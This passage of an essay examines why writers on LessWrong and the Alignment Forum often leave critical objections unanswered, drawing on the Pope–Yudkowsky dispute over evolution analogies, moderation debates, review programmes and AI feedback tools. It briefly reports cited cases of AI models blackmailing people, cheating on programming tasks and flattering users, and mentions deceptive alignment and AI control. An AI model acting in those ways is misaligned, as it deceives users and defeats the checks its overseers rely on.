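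Yudkowsky's colleague Soares came closer to replying. In late 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose published an essay arguing that AI would be easy to control, and Soares posted some quick takes on it in the absence of "a more polished response". He brought up evolution again and accused them of confusing an AI that can work out what humans want with one that cares about it. Pope said he had only briefly skimmed the response, but answered that Soares had misunderstood the essay and that evolution analogies were bad for reasons Pope had given at length elsewhere. An onlooker remarked that each side now accused the other of misunderstanding it, and suggested a live conversation.

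The fullest answers came from people outside MIRI, and they mostly concerned a follow-up post. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputed the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its good behavior fails to keep up. MIRI's writers compare this leap to the way human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope argued that this growth had a cause specific to evolution. Animals go through billions of steps of learning in their lives, and nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die. Human culture let each generation keep some of what the last had learned. AI training does not lose its results in this way, so developers cannot cause a similar leap by fixing the loss.

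The post won first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. The prize prompted a long rebuttal, *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. Another critic doubted the biology, arguing that animals already pass things on to their young in many ways besides genes, such as teaching and the dams that beavers leave behind. It would therefore be odd if such a large gain had gone unused until humans evolved.

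Pope's objection to item 16 has received many answers, some of them good, but a detailed one from Yudkowsky is harder to find. The available sources show only his reply about something else, a reported compliment to Vaniver, and some half-remembered tweets.

### The 2025 book and its critics

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", repeats the comparison with evolution.

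Two months later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) repeated much of Pope's objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and began by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world, so they are not neutral. They argued that natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains none of what a person learns, while gradient descent can adjust every parameter of a network. They therefore thought gradient descent was more like a child's learning than like evolution. They concluded that you do get what you train for, just as someone who grows up in a culture where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

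The example shows that training can have predictable results. But the child is born with a brain that evolved for living among people and learning their customs, and the two sides disagree about whether an AI starts with anything comparable.

Their larger complaint was about evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating on programming tasks and flattering users, and say this is what one would expect from systems with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues replied that these behaviors are all very human. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI's friendliness tells us little about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. The critics compared this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible, but you would want specific evidence before believing it.

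Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares is confirmed to have replied to the essay, but other people did. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* reproduced the text on LessWrong with comments inserted where its poster saw possible errors. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* accepted that arguments for a likely catastrophe are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but added that this does not make them wrong. One LessWrong user responded to the claim that developers can make AI safe by trial and error, as happened with cars and planes. This user wrote that getting better at aligning weak models does not change the fact that the first model able to kill everyone has to be safe on the first try.

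The essay was also slow to reach the forums. It came out on the company's site on 25 November 2025, and a LessWrong user noted that they had not seen anyone there discuss it. A reader, Vasco Grilo, copied it to the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 January 2026, as Barnett and colleagues had not posted it there themselves.

MIRI did respond to some objections about evolution. Critics said that evolution had not failed so badly, since most people still want children, and MIRI answered that this would change as technology improved. But one reviewer, who thought the book better argued than some of Yudkowsky's earlier work, complained that it mostly did not address the differences between evolution and AI training. Someone defended the book against this review, and a commenter said that the defence was also missing something on this subject.

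### Less famous cases

Several people separately compared AI development to selective breeding, which makes the comparison a good test of how lesser-known critics fare. Unlike evolution, a dog breeder knows what she wants, watches how the puppies turn out and chooses which to breed from. If AI developers are more like breeders than like evolution, the outlook for alignment is better.

One user raised this with MIRI in a comment. The user had found nothing about breeding in the online resources for chapter 4, and asked whether MIRI had no response or had just not got around to writing one. A MIRI staff member who was not a technical researcher saw the comment through a message on the organisation's internal chat and wrote an answer. The staff member thought the answer was right, but warned that, as far as they remembered, neither Soares nor Yudkowsky, who wrote the book, had seen the answer,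 and guessed that both would be lukewarm about it at best.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes the argument in a full post responding to the same chapter. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares has a confirmed answer to it, or to *The evolution argument sucks*, another reply post, though the latter drew a lively discussion. One commenter argued that humans have far more babies than chance would predict and far fewer than they could, so whether that counts as success or failure for evolution is a matter of interpretation. The post's author accepted criticism of one line and rewrote it.

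These cases are few, and the book's authors may have answered in an interview or on another site. None of the cases involves an author known to have left before answering. Such authors are hard to identify, since few people announce that they have stopped reading comments. Pope's LessWrong user page, for example, lists what he has posted but can't show whether he still reads the replies.

### Why the famous cases are the ones on record

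All three of these critics were writing about a well-known book. When an objection to a post by an unknown author goes unanswered, there is much less likely to be a record of it, because somebody has to care enough to complain. Pope's first post on evolution shows how easily a lack of reply can go unnoticed, since hardly anyone seems to have remarked on Yudkowsky's silence about it until Pope mentioned it during the quarrel over the podcast.

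Some made-up numbers show how much this could distort the picture. Suppose readers make 1,000 substantive objections in a year, 50 to famous authors and 950 to everyone else, and half of each group go unanswered. That makes 25 silences by famous authors and 475 by others. If people complain publicly about 40% of the famous authors' silences and 1% of the rest, there will be ten complaints about famous authors and roughly five about everyone else. Two-thirds of the complaints would then concern famous authors, who were responsible for only 5% of the silences.

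The recorded cases were probably also more likely to get an answer than cases where nobody complained. A complaint can itself prompt a reply, as it did when SoerenMind asked about takeoff and when the commenter asked MIRI about breeding.

The reasons for silence may also differ. Yudkowsky has more critics than he could ever answer, while someone whose post has four comments is more likely to have missed the objection, lost interest in the subject or left the site. Studying only the famous disputes would therefore reveal very little about why objections to less famous posts go unanswered.

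Measuring how often ordinary objections go unanswered would require picking posts at random, deciding which comments were substantive before looking at who replied, and only then searching for answers. The cases of Christiano, Pope and the 2025 book were not chosen this way. They show that authors sometimes answer late, answer in part or leave the reply to others, but they cannot show how often.

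## What authors say about why they do not reply

In 2019 Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked why so many alignment researchers hardly ever posted or commented there or on the Alignment Forum. Dai had met some of them at a research retreat and knew that many read at least some of the posts, but had little chance to ask why they didn't take part, so the disincentives listed in Dai's post were speculation. The comments are better evidence because several researchers gave their own reasons there. They mostly explained why they took so little part in general, and nobody asked them about a particular critique they hadn't answered. Still, someone who finds commenting slow and unpleasant will probably feel the same about replying to a critic.

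### Critics who start from different assumptions

Shah answered that most of the audience worked from assumptions he did not share and could not easily describe. He first called them the MIRI viewpoint, then "viewpoint X" to make clear that he had not defined it. He saw it in which posts and comments got votes, what people wrote about, and who replied to him. Two features bothered him most: a concern with exact precision rather than robustness to errors, and a habit of picturing AI systems as maximizing an explicit utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how good they are. He thought it fairly likely that a critical comment from someone with that viewpoint would be no use to him, but wrote that "I'll feel obligated to reply anyway". Dai suggested not feeling obligated, and Shah agreed but said this was hard in practice.

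An author in that position can escape the duty by posting less, because there is then no post for an unanswered objection to appear under.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether Shah was right about those critics. A comment that rejects an author's premises may be useless to the author, who has already considered them and wants to move on, but very useful to a reader who hasn't.

Another participant said that feedback is unpleasant when it misses what interests the author about the subject, and that the author then feels a need to respond for the sake of bystanders, who might otherwise assume there is no good answer. But if a critic attacks a claim that the author never made, a reply may suggest to readers that the author had been making it all along. Someone proposed a stock reply, roughly that the point was reasonable but had little to do with the main thesis, so the author would not answer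 it in detail, and then wondered whether this was rude. Such a reply would usually be partial at best, but it would still tell readers that the author had read the objection and thought it beside the point.

Users disagree about how much pressure authors face to reply. In a 2020 discussion, one user reported occasionally ignoring questions and comments without suffering for it, and attributed another author's sense of obligation to personal psychology. Another user blamed the voting system, saying that one or two strong upvotes, which count for more than ordinary ones, can make readers seem to widely agree with a comment, so the author feels pressure to answer it.

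### What a reply costs

Bensinger attributed MIRI's silence on takeoff mostly to lack of time, and several people in the 2019 discussion gave the same reason. One of them thought that conversations in person added more value per minute. Quick comments would have saved this person time but contained mistakes, which people excuse in a short conversation but which stay on the page in a comment and make its writer look careless. Another participant sometimes held back from commenting because they dreaded obsessively checking for responses afterwards. One user, by contrast, found that talking about a technical subject took more time and energy than writing about it, and suspected that the people missing from the site were mainly those who felt the opposite.

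Shah and Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, were discussing impact measures, which are ways of measuring how much an AI disturbs its surroundings. They began with long comments under a post, then switched to private messages. Shah estimated that the switch helped them reach a shared understanding about five times faster. He mostly credited the quick back-and-forth, but said privacy and the format also helped somewhat. In a comment he felt he had to go into some depth and justify what he wrote, while in a message he could just state it and explain only the points Turner disputed. He said it made no difference that other people couldn't join in.

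The drawback was that hardly anyone else could have followed the conversation. Shah posted a summary, but he doubted that even he would understand the messages two months later. Dai pointed out that people who talk this way typically don't publish the transcript, so nobody else can learn from it or spot a mistake that both are making.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave a different estimate of the effort ratio, which is the time needed to answer a criticism divided by the time needed to write it. His best guess, in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), which announced a three-year ban on a persistent critic, was that an answer most people will accept takes about five times as long as the criticism. (He wrote the ratio the wrong way round, but the context makes his meaning clear.)

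If the effort ratio is five, answering a comment that took 15 minutes to write takes 75 minutes. Suppose twelve readers each spend 15 minutes on a critical comment under Mara's post about catching deceptive AI systems. They spend three hours in total, and Mara needs 15 hours, about two working days, to answer them all. If only three comments are substantive and she answers just those, she needs three and three-quarter hours. But she has to read all twelve to find those three, and the other nine critics may complain that she is ignoring them.

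Shah's factor of five compares two ways of holding the same discussion, while Habryka's compares the work of two people within one discussion. So Mara can't divide her 15 hours by Shah's five and expect to finish in three. Shah's messages had to satisfy only Turner, who knew the subject, whereas Habryka was estimating the time needed for an answer that onlookers would receive well. Both numbers are rough, since Shah's comes from a single conversation that he offered as an extreme example, and Habryka gave no measurements for his.

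The effort ratio must vary a great deal between objections. "How did you choose the test cases?" takes ten seconds to type. Mara can paste in her rule for choosing them if she wrote it down, but otherwise she may have to repeat the work. A long criticism that rests on a misreading may need only a few sentences in reply, as Pope's objection about self-improvement did.

### Does the effort ratio matter?

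Habryka said that a critic can leave a thread at any point without anyone minding, while the author usually feels responsible for answering. He thought this imbalance was harmless where people trust one another, but he worried that a hostile critic could wear down almost any author by asking question after question, however good the post was. He compared this to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker knocks a website offline by flooding it with requests.

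Zack Davis, who has written more than a hundred LessWrong posts and is a friend of the banned critic, replied in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026) that effort ratios are "logically irrelevant". Davis argued that asking naturally takes less effort than answering because checking a piece of work is often easier than producing it. An author who wants to know the truth gains from any question that exposes a real flaw, and readers can downvote questions that aren't worth answering. Even an author who cares only about status has little to fear, since probing questions rarely get high karma, thorough answers often do, and nobody thinks a famous author must be worse than an unknown one for having more critics.

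Davis is right that the ratio has no bearing on whether a question is good, since a hole in an argument is real even if someone found it in ten seconds. But the ratio can still help explain why authors stay silent, even if it doesn't excuse them. Mara loses 15 hours whatever she learns from them. Downvotes would spare her some of the work only if readers used them on weak questions, and Habryka thinks they rarely do. In the threads he was complaining about, he believed that nearly all the votes a few replies down came from moderators and a handful of very active users. Davis answered that a community that can't tell good criticism from bad has bigger problems. Perhaps it does, but Mara still has to decide whether to spend her weekend replying.

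Other people read a public reply, so comparing the author's time with the critic's may be the wrong calculation. *why i prefer public conversations* opens with a remark by Yudkowsky, who usually declined to correspond with a single person because it took as much time and energy as "talking to thousands of people". Spending 75 minutes on a public reply could be worthwhile if hundreds of readers share the objection, but if only one person has it and nobody else will open the thread, replying would be much like private correspondence.

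### Authors who left

Some authors stopped replying because they had largely stopped using the site. In a 2025 entry in *sunwillrise's Shortform*, a page of brief posts, the user sunwillrise listed well-known writers who had gone quiet. Turner spent most of his time elsewhere and Pope all of his, Ngo had slowed down considerably, and Yudkowsky commented about once every three months. Dai, who had worried in 2019 about other people's absence, had written no posts for over a year but still joined discussions. The list was one reader's impression, and sunwillrise corrected it after another user pointed out that one author's farewell was an April Fools' joke.

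Turner's departure is better documented. In *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home*, he wrote "I don't want to be on LessWrong anymore." He said that the site and parts of the community around it did not meet his standards for discourse, truth-seeking, charity and community health, and that he would mostly elaborate another time because this was "a happy post". On his LessWrong profile, he says he doesn't use the site much anymore, but the page also lists more recent posts and comments of his.

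The essayist gwern, also on sunwillrise's list, answered in the same discussion and had no particular grievance. gwern had moved to a personal website long before, had far more to write than in 2015, and got less out of arguing than when starting out. Being able to ban an unwelcome commenter would have changed this only slightly. gwern would be suspicious of any prolific writer who posted as much on LessWrong in 2025 as ten years earlier. Ben Pace, one of the site's moderators, added that most people do not keep up a blog for ten years, so anyone who blames the site for a departure has to show that it wasn't normal turnover. That seems a sensible starting point. Turner's complaint about the site is evidence only about Turner's own case, and the others on the list may have left for reasons like gwern's.

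Habryka reported in 2020 that, as far as he could tell from their conversations, Yudkowsky had stopped engaging with LessWrong primarily because he felt that people thought he was obliged to respond to them. Yudkowsky had only ever answered a very small fraction of comments, so the expectation seems to have been a large part of the burden. Habryka added that almost every prominent long-term author he had talked to had a similar experience. In 2021, Yudkowsky himself attributed his silence about takeoff to futility and exhaustion.

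Reports of what other authors feel can be wrong, as Davis found when checking a related claim. In 2025 Habryka guessed that Achmiz's comments discouraged more than half of the regular authors who had received many of them, and he named five people, including himself and Yudkowsky. He also named Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, who told Davis that he couldn't remember any personal experience of Achmiz. Habryka replied that the name had come up in a conversation in about 2019, which Alexander had probably forgotten. When asked again in 2026, Alexander still didn't remember but basically trusted Habryka. Jacob Falkovich, another of the five, had written in 2018 that his negative feeling about Achmiz "flipped entirely to become positive" once he learned that Achmiz was being disagreeable on purpose. Habryka thought this case was more complicated than Davis presented it.

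Davis also found first-hand testimony supporting Habryka. Duncan Sabien, a prominent author, had reported withholding a post from the site because of Achmiz. So the problem Habryka described was real for at least one person, but his list is a poor guide to how many others it affected. The list could be unreliable without anyone being dishonest, because after six years one person may remember a passing remark as a serious complaint and the other may not remember it at all.

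Nobody in these discussions traced what happened to the objections under the departed authors' posts, but a few details suggest how readers could miss criticisms or replies. Turner copied all 120 of his LessWrong posts to his new site, so someone who reads a post there may never see the criticisms under the original. gwern argues with Achmiz on IRC, an old chat system, where few other LessWrong readers will see the exchange. In the discussion of sunwillrise's list, Achmiz pointed out that most links in old posts to the website of lukeprog, another once-prominent author, are now dead. If lukeprog ever answered a critic there, the reply would be hard to find.

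### Whether a reply would change anything

In 2019, Shah told Dai that he planned to keep taking part. In a 2025 comment under Raemon's post *the title is reasonable*, he wrote that he "just gave up on LW group epistemics", meaning how LessWrong's users reason and weigh ideas together. He had given up gradually, engaging with fewer topics as more of them came to seem hopeless.

Raemon had suggested that people who see a false idea spreading should write up what they think is true and argue for it. Shah saw no point in this because, in his experience, sensationalism was what changed minds on LessWrong, and careful arguments could not compete with it. He said that he could go through what Raemon's post got wrong, but this would not produce a one-sentence takedown fit for Twitter, so it would achieve nothing. Shah was the critic here rather than the author, but an author who agreed with him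 would have as little reason to reply.

Others in the discussion were less pessimistic. Lukas Finnveden believed that Christiano's post about his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky had changed some minds. Shah called it a great post but thought it had mostly helped people who no longer wrote on the site, and he did not expect to write anything as good himself. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, still argued often on LessWrong. Doing so sharpened his own thinking, and he believed that he and his colleagues had made other users more thoughtful about AI risk.

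Shlegeris also admitted spending more time on it than he endorsed, because it upset him when people there were wrong. That weekend he had been arguing partly to put off writing an article for computer security experts. Raemon said that this sort of irritation increases the amount of public argument but distorts which conversations people have. If so, authors will tend to answer the comments that annoy them most, which may not be the ones that most damage their claims.

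Turner had complained that comment threads don't often change anyone's important beliefs, and that people in them seem to be "defensively explaining why they aren't idiots". Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had a more forgiving explanation. The two had been arguing, without persuading each other, about deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI behaves well during training only because it is hiding other goals. Hubinger had worked on the subject for years, as he assumed Turner had, and neither could fit everything he knew into a short chain of comments, so Hubinger thought it would be odd if such a chain easily changed either man's view. He thought the only good medium for questions like this was a private conversation in person, though he considered LessWrong one of the least bad substitutes.

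Turner thought about this for a year and then disagreed, citing three experiences of his own. Over two weeks in early 2022, he discarded his entire view of alignment, which he had built up over four years, because of arguments from Pope that he had mostly read in Google Docs comment threads. A few months later, while reading a paper, he asked himself what evidence there was that AI systems learn to pursue the reward signal used to train them. He could think of hardly any, and changed his mind in about ten minutes, after thousands of hours spent on related questions. In early 2023, an experiment seemed to contradict shard theory, an account he had helped develop of how training shapes an AI's values. He went for a walk and considered that the whole theory might be wrong. When he returned, he found that he had plotted the data incorrectly and the prediction had been right. Turner concluded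 that people in comment sections work hard to avoid looking wrong and forget that they are supposed to be seeking the truth.

His examples show that a person can give up a long-held view quickly, but none of them took place in a public comment thread. The second involved no critic, and the third involved neither a critic nor, in the end, a change of mind. Hubinger could accept all three and still expect public threads to achieve little. The episode with Pope is harder for him to explain. A comment in a Google Doc carries no more information than a comment on a website, so if low bandwidth were the only problem, Pope should have failed too. The obvious difference is that a shared document has no crowd of strangers and no vote count, which favors Turner's explanation. Pope may also have had a more willing reader than most critics get.

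Turner changed his mind in ten minutes, but he appears to have qualified his new conclusion since then. He has referred to "my update towards expecting reward-seeking", although he maintains that it is misleading to say that models "get reward".

Hubinger's view also leaves out the audience. An author who is sure that no short exchange could change either side's mind gains little by replying, even to a good objection. But most people reading the thread have not spent years on deceptive alignment, and a one-paragraph reply might well persuade them.

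### The reason authors seldom give

Hardly anyone in these discussions says "I read the objection and had no answer." Davis comes closest. Some years ago, disappointed by how readers had understood the ending of a post, Davis emailed Achmiz for help revising it. Achmiz found fault with one explanation after another, including an analogy Davis was very fond of, and Davis eventually cut the analogy. Davis now thinks that failing to satisfy such a questioner, given enough time, is "an alarming warning sign" of not having understood the subject. Yudkowsky made a smaller admission of this kind in his remark about the one argument of Christiano's that he couldn't answer.

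Being unable to defend a published claim is embarrassing, so authors have an obvious motive to give other explanations, such as being too busy. They may also not know whether they could have met an objection, because they decided within a minute that it wasn't worth pursuing. An author who says a reply "didn't seem productive" can therefore be sincere even when the argument has a weak point.

The people who gave reasons are an unusual group. Everyone who answered Dai in 2019 was participating in LessWrong, while the researchers whose absence had prompted the question were the least likely to see it. Some authors also have only mundane reasons for not replying. One who prefers public discussion reads every comment but often doesn't reply, sometimes perhaps because the comment is already complete.

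When an author claims to have been too busy to reply, readers can at least check what else the author was doing. If Mara says she is too busy to answer Tomas but writes long replies to five friendly comments in the same week, lack of time can't be her only reason. She might still have a good answer to Tomas, and have replied to the friendly comments because they are more pleasant to answer and usually take less work.

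## Comments on old posts, and attempts to bring objections back

Authors are less likely to see an objection that arrives late, and they can't decide whether it is worth answering until they see it. LessWrong lets people comment on posts of any age. A new member who had just commented on a post by Dai, then found that it was four years old, asked whether this was bad manners. Several people said it was fine, and one said they loved getting such comments. But a member of the site team warned that comments on old posts are "unlikely to be seen, voted on, or responded to".

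The new member had found Dai's post in a slot at the top of the page where LessWrong promotes older writing. So even a comment on a post the site was promoting could easily go unnoticed. The question made the team member think the slot should show when someone has added a comment.

New comments on old posts are easy to miss, largely because the front page favors new posts and a new comment doesn't make an old post count as new. Older message boards listed threads by their latest reply, so one comment could bring a three-year-old discussion back to the top. On LessWrong a new comment goes into a list of recent comments, but people write so many that it soon drops off. Few readers are left to vote on it, so it may also sit below older comments with more karma. An author who has stopped checking notifications will probably miss it too.

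Late replies within a thread also tend to get fewer readers. One moderator's gut feeling was that each level down in a comment thread loses about half the readers, so if 800 people read a comment, about 100 would read a reply three levels below it. The moderator therefore recommended continuing long discussions in a new post, and had considered a special "response post" feature but never found a good design for it.

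Nobody seems to have published a count of how often authors on either site reply to comments, or of how many comments arrive a day, a month or a year after a post. The numbers should be fairly easy to collect, since every comment has a date and a username. For now, the evidence is mostly the impressions of people who run or use the sites. One user, for example, said they had often put effort into comments on posts that explicitly asked for feedback, and the authors had ignored them.

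### Posts that nobody commented on

Evan Murphy came closest to a count in early 2022. On a weekly call for alignment researchers, Vanessa Kosoy had mentioned a post, written with the user Diffractor, that had received no comments in more than five weeks. It proposed a formal theory of naturalized induction, which concerns how an agent should form beliefs about a world it is part of. Murphy understood it to be the first formal decision theory to achieve naturalized induction, a problem that had been open for years. If that post could go without comments, others might have too.

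For *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*, Murphy went through about 200 Alignment Forum posts and listed those that met four conditions:

- The post had at least 20 points, a threshold Murphy called arbitrary.
- Nobody but its authors had commented on it or linked to it on the Forum.
- It was more than two weeks old.
- It was original research rather than, say, an event announcement.

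Murphy offered the list as examples and did not claim it was complete. Some of the posts might have been so clear that nobody had anything to add, and others might have had comments on LessWrong that never reached the Forum.

The search looked for posts without comments, and those posts have no objections in their threads for an author to answer. A post with ten serious objections and no reply from its author would have failed Murphy's second condition, but the search would not have counted it. The search does show that readers can like a piece of research and still leave no public criticism of it.

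One reader of Kosoy's post explained that they had really wanted to look into it, but put it off because of the dense new notation and then forgot. They also had a new baby and were answering reviewers' comments on a paper they hoped to publish. The paper took priority because a journal was waiting for their reply, while no one expected their comment on the post.

In the same discussion, Jon Garcia suggested letting authors or readers flag a post as needing feedback. The flag would push the post back up the front page from time to time, and the effect would fade as comments came in. Someone else thought authors would forget to remove the flag, so the site should remove it after each new comment unless the author put it back. They also suggested limiting each author to two or three flags, or giving commenters double karma, with the extra coming from the author's own. Murphy wanted people to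 risk leaving a bad comment rather than none, since a point that seems obvious to the commenter may be just what the author needs.

None of these ideas appears to have become a feature, and they would have done little to get objections answered. Garcia's flag fades when a post gets comments, so Tomas's objection would have helped push Mara's post off the front page. To get Mara to answer, readers would need a way to flag Tomas's comment.

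### Volunteer peer review

A more ambitious project was already under way when Murphy wrote. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, adamShimi (2021) announced a plan to review Forum posts in depth with two other volunteers, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret. They would ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, and eventually draft guidelines for an official review process.

Authors were keen to have their work reviewed. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, put forward several of his own posts and invited reviewers to try to refute them. Charlie Steiner had a post that had never received any feedback. Daniel Kokotajlo offered his criticism of an argument by Armstrong and Mindermann that many people had cited approvingly. If he was right, the argument was bad but still seemed to be widely accepted, and he wanted a third person to work out what was going on.

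This was an ideal case for the project, because a well-known claim had drawn an objection and readers hadn't agreed on which was right. But when adamShimi asked Kokotajlo which of his posts mattered most, Kokotajlo chose a different one, on how much computing power advanced AI would need, because it had more bearing on people's decisions. The reviewers then reviewed that post.

Their second review shows how much work they put in. Jérémy Perret examined a research agenda by Abram Demski, which proposed that AI systems should learn norms even though no human feedback about those norms is fully reliable. Demski's main example was language, which people learn without a perfect set of rules. Perret objected that language has no single correct usage for a learner to approach, because journalism and fiction, for example, follow different standards. He also noted that the agenda did not argue that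 its goals were critical for safety, but that Demski had done so in a later post, which readers of the original page alone would probably have missed.

The project had tried to make up for a shortage of careful critics. When someone asked under Murphy's post whether it was still going, one of its organisers replied that it was "dead at the moment". The organiser still thought peer review mattered a lot, but none of the three had enough time for such detailed reviews.

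Commenters may lack knowledge as well as time. In the discussion of *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, which explored a review process just for alignment, one researcher tentatively predicted that the reviews would not engage well with details. They thought comments on the two sites already did this poorly, and that typical commenters did not know enough.

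### The Annual Review

LessWrong's Annual Review has lasted much longer. It began with the posts of 2018, and *The LessWrong 2018 Review* presented it as an experiment in improving the site's long-term feedback and rewards. The organisers of that first round asked for criticism. According to *Please critique things for the Review*, they offered reviewers $2,000 in prize money, as much as the top-rated authors, and let nominated authors withdraw, though none did.

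The Review now has three phases, which *Are we full of bullshit?* set out for the posts of 2024. Users first vote on how important each post was. Each user has 500 points, and strong votes use disproportionately more of them: a vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. Posts with at least two positive votes go on to a month of discussion, when people write reviews. Posts with at least one review then go to a final vote, and the site displays the top 50.

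Most posts never get that far. These are the figures from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting results for the 2024 Review*:

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |

About 4% of the posts from 2024 reached the third row, though a few others may have had a review but a negative vote total. The selection also favors posts that somebody still admires. A forgotten fad is unlikely to be nominated, so the review is unlikely to bring back any good objections in its comments.

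For the posts that do get through, the Review can make an old objection visible again. A critical review with 10 or more karma appears as a one-line comment wherever the site promotes the post. For example, people skimming the list of best posts see Wentworth's disagreement beside a leading post on AI control (research on using AI systems safely even if they may be working against us). The team also asks anyone who knows of a public response to a post to write a short review linking to it. This could bring back a reply post that the author overlooked for a year.

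*Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* says the Review would ideally lead to notable errors getting fixed. In practice, people disagree about what counts as an error, possibly including the post's author, so the team settled for making sure that future readers can see the disagreement. In the same post, the team extended the discussion phase because the leading posts needed more thorough evaluation, especially from critics.

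Critics also have a reason to hold back. A post with no reviews can't enter the final vote, so the first person to attack it may help it get in. One user said a critic could wait for someone else to write a favorable review, but called this a nuisance and proposed that critical reviews not count towards the requirement. A reply added that any review also bumps the post onto the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it. Another user wanted a separate contest for posts that were popular at the time but turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. A defender of the Review replied that you could already find those posts by comparing their original karma with their results.

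Achmiz, the critic whom Habryka later banned, had a more basic objection. Habryka thought the Review was the right time to dig into a post's flaws and was sad that Achmiz hardly took part. Achmiz found it overwhelming to consider so many posts so quickly, and argued that a year was too long to wait. Software designers test a rough sketch on users before building anything, because a test of the finished product comes too late to change the design. Critics should likewise challenge an idea before a dozen other posts have built on it.

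Achmiz was right about the order in which things should happen, but early criticism doesn't help if the author ignores it. The Review gives readers, who may be citing the post by then, another chance to notice the objection. It doesn't require the author to answer, although some authors return to review their own posts.

### Making it easier to reply

Another approach is to make replying less work. In about 2009, Dai complained that many LessWrong discussions ended without anyone, including the last commenter, knowing why. Dai proposed a menu that would let people react to a reply to their comment in a couple of clicks. The options included "I agree", "I need to think about this more", "I already addressed this before" and "I disagree, but don't want to bother writing out why." Ten years later, Dai suggested the idea again as a quick way for Shah to deal with comments he felt obliged to answer.

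Some users disliked the idea. One said their honest answer would usually be that they had left the computer for a week and hadn't clicked on anything. Another found that promising to explain later made them less likely to do it. A third thought people should just pester anyone who failed to answer an important comment, and gave everyone permission to pester them.

Most of Dai's options would leave an objection unanswered in the sense used here, because a click does not address what the critic wrote. They would still have been useful, because if Mara had clicked "I disagree", readers would know that she had seen Tomas's objection and was not persuaded, which would rule out two common explanations for her silence.

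The nearest thing LessWrong has built is a set of one-click reactions, which it extended to all posts in 2023, as *Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts, though still just experimenting* announced. Users can attach a reaction to a particular passage in a comment. But reactions are optional, so readers can't infer anything when the author doesn't react.

One user, frustrated that discussions died after a few days, wanted LessWrong to keep a few posts on the front page for a month and perhaps have people commit to taking part. As an experiment, they pledged to respond to every comment on their own post for a month. They later added that they wouldn't answer some comments because those didn't seem worth responding to.

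LessWrong's Dialogues feature did more to change how people talked. *Announcing Dialogues* (2023) introduced a format in which a few invited people write to one another, much as Shah and Turner had done in private, but in a shared document that they can publish. Each can see what the others are typing and draft an answer at the same time. The format was meant to get people to explain their views in depth, because it is easier to explain something to one person than to everybody. The announcement also asked participants not to leave a partner waiting for more than a day without saying when they would be back or that they wanted to stop.

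The team had run only about ten dialogues by then. Under the announcement, Habryka listed topics he would like to discuss, including Pope's critiques of the argument from evolution. He felt that they made some valid points but did not address the reasons for his own view, and he wanted to debate this with someone who thought he should spend more time on them. He already suspected he might be missing something, and he was prepared to spend five to ten hours on a good dialogue. Dialogues need two willing people, so they can help an author who finds comment threads slow or unpleasant, but they can't help a critic if the author doesn't want to talk.

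### AI critics

In *Virtual Comments*, gwern proposed simulating LessWrong users so that authors could get criticism before publishing. The idea came out of a conversation with Habryka and Rafe Kennedy in August 2024. A language model trained on the site's posts and comments would generate the comments that Yudkowsky, Christiano or gwern might leave on a draft. It would then predict each comment's karma, and the software would discard those with low predictions. If a model can predict an obvious objection from Yudkowsky, gwern argued, the author might as well address it straight away, especially since Yudkowsky himself is unlikely to comment.

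Habryka showed gwern some early outputs that revealed a problem. High-karma comments often contain strong evidence, such as personal experience, so a model asked to write one may invent that evidence. For example, under a post suggesting that a technique might help, the simulated gwern could claim to have tried it more than 100 times without success, which would be very valuable to know if it were true.

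The simulated comments would also disappear when the author published the post. This is kind to authors, but if Mara saw a simulated version of Tomas's objection, could not answer it and published anyway, her readers would never know she had seen it.

People were already using a simpler tool, RoastMyPost, by December 2025. It can import a post directly from LessWrong and check its facts, logic, mathematics and links, among other things, according to *Announcing RoastMyPost*. It splits the post into pieces, examines each one, and discards some of its criticisms after a final look at the whole. Its developer preferred showing too many possible errors to showing too few, and warned that many would be false alarms.

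Users found many mistaken objections. On one post, the tool found two real problems, a technical misstatement and a stray "the", but it also repeatedly flagged leaps in the introduction as unsupported when the second half of the post justified them. Another author had quoted a fictional scenario, and the fact checker treated the company in it as one the author believed to be real. The logic checker wrongly reported that GPT-5 and Grok 4 did not exist. These mistakes probably reflect the tool's design and the models of 2025 more than what AI can do now. The developer thought a deep review using a top model of the time might cost $10 to $50 per 5,000 words, still far less than a day of an expert's time.

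In March 2026 LessWrong added AI help to its editor. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* explains that authors can give an AI agent access to a draft, and the agent can leave comments in the margin and suggest changes. It also required authors to put in a marked block any text that an AI wrote or substantially rewrote. The moderators' reason was that readers want to know what the author believes, and asking why an author is so confident of a claim is no use if the author never held it.

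That reasoning applies to replies too. If Mara replied to Tomas by pasting in an AI's answer without thinking it through, the AI would be in the same position as Ines, and Tomas still wouldn't know whether Mara agreed with the answer.

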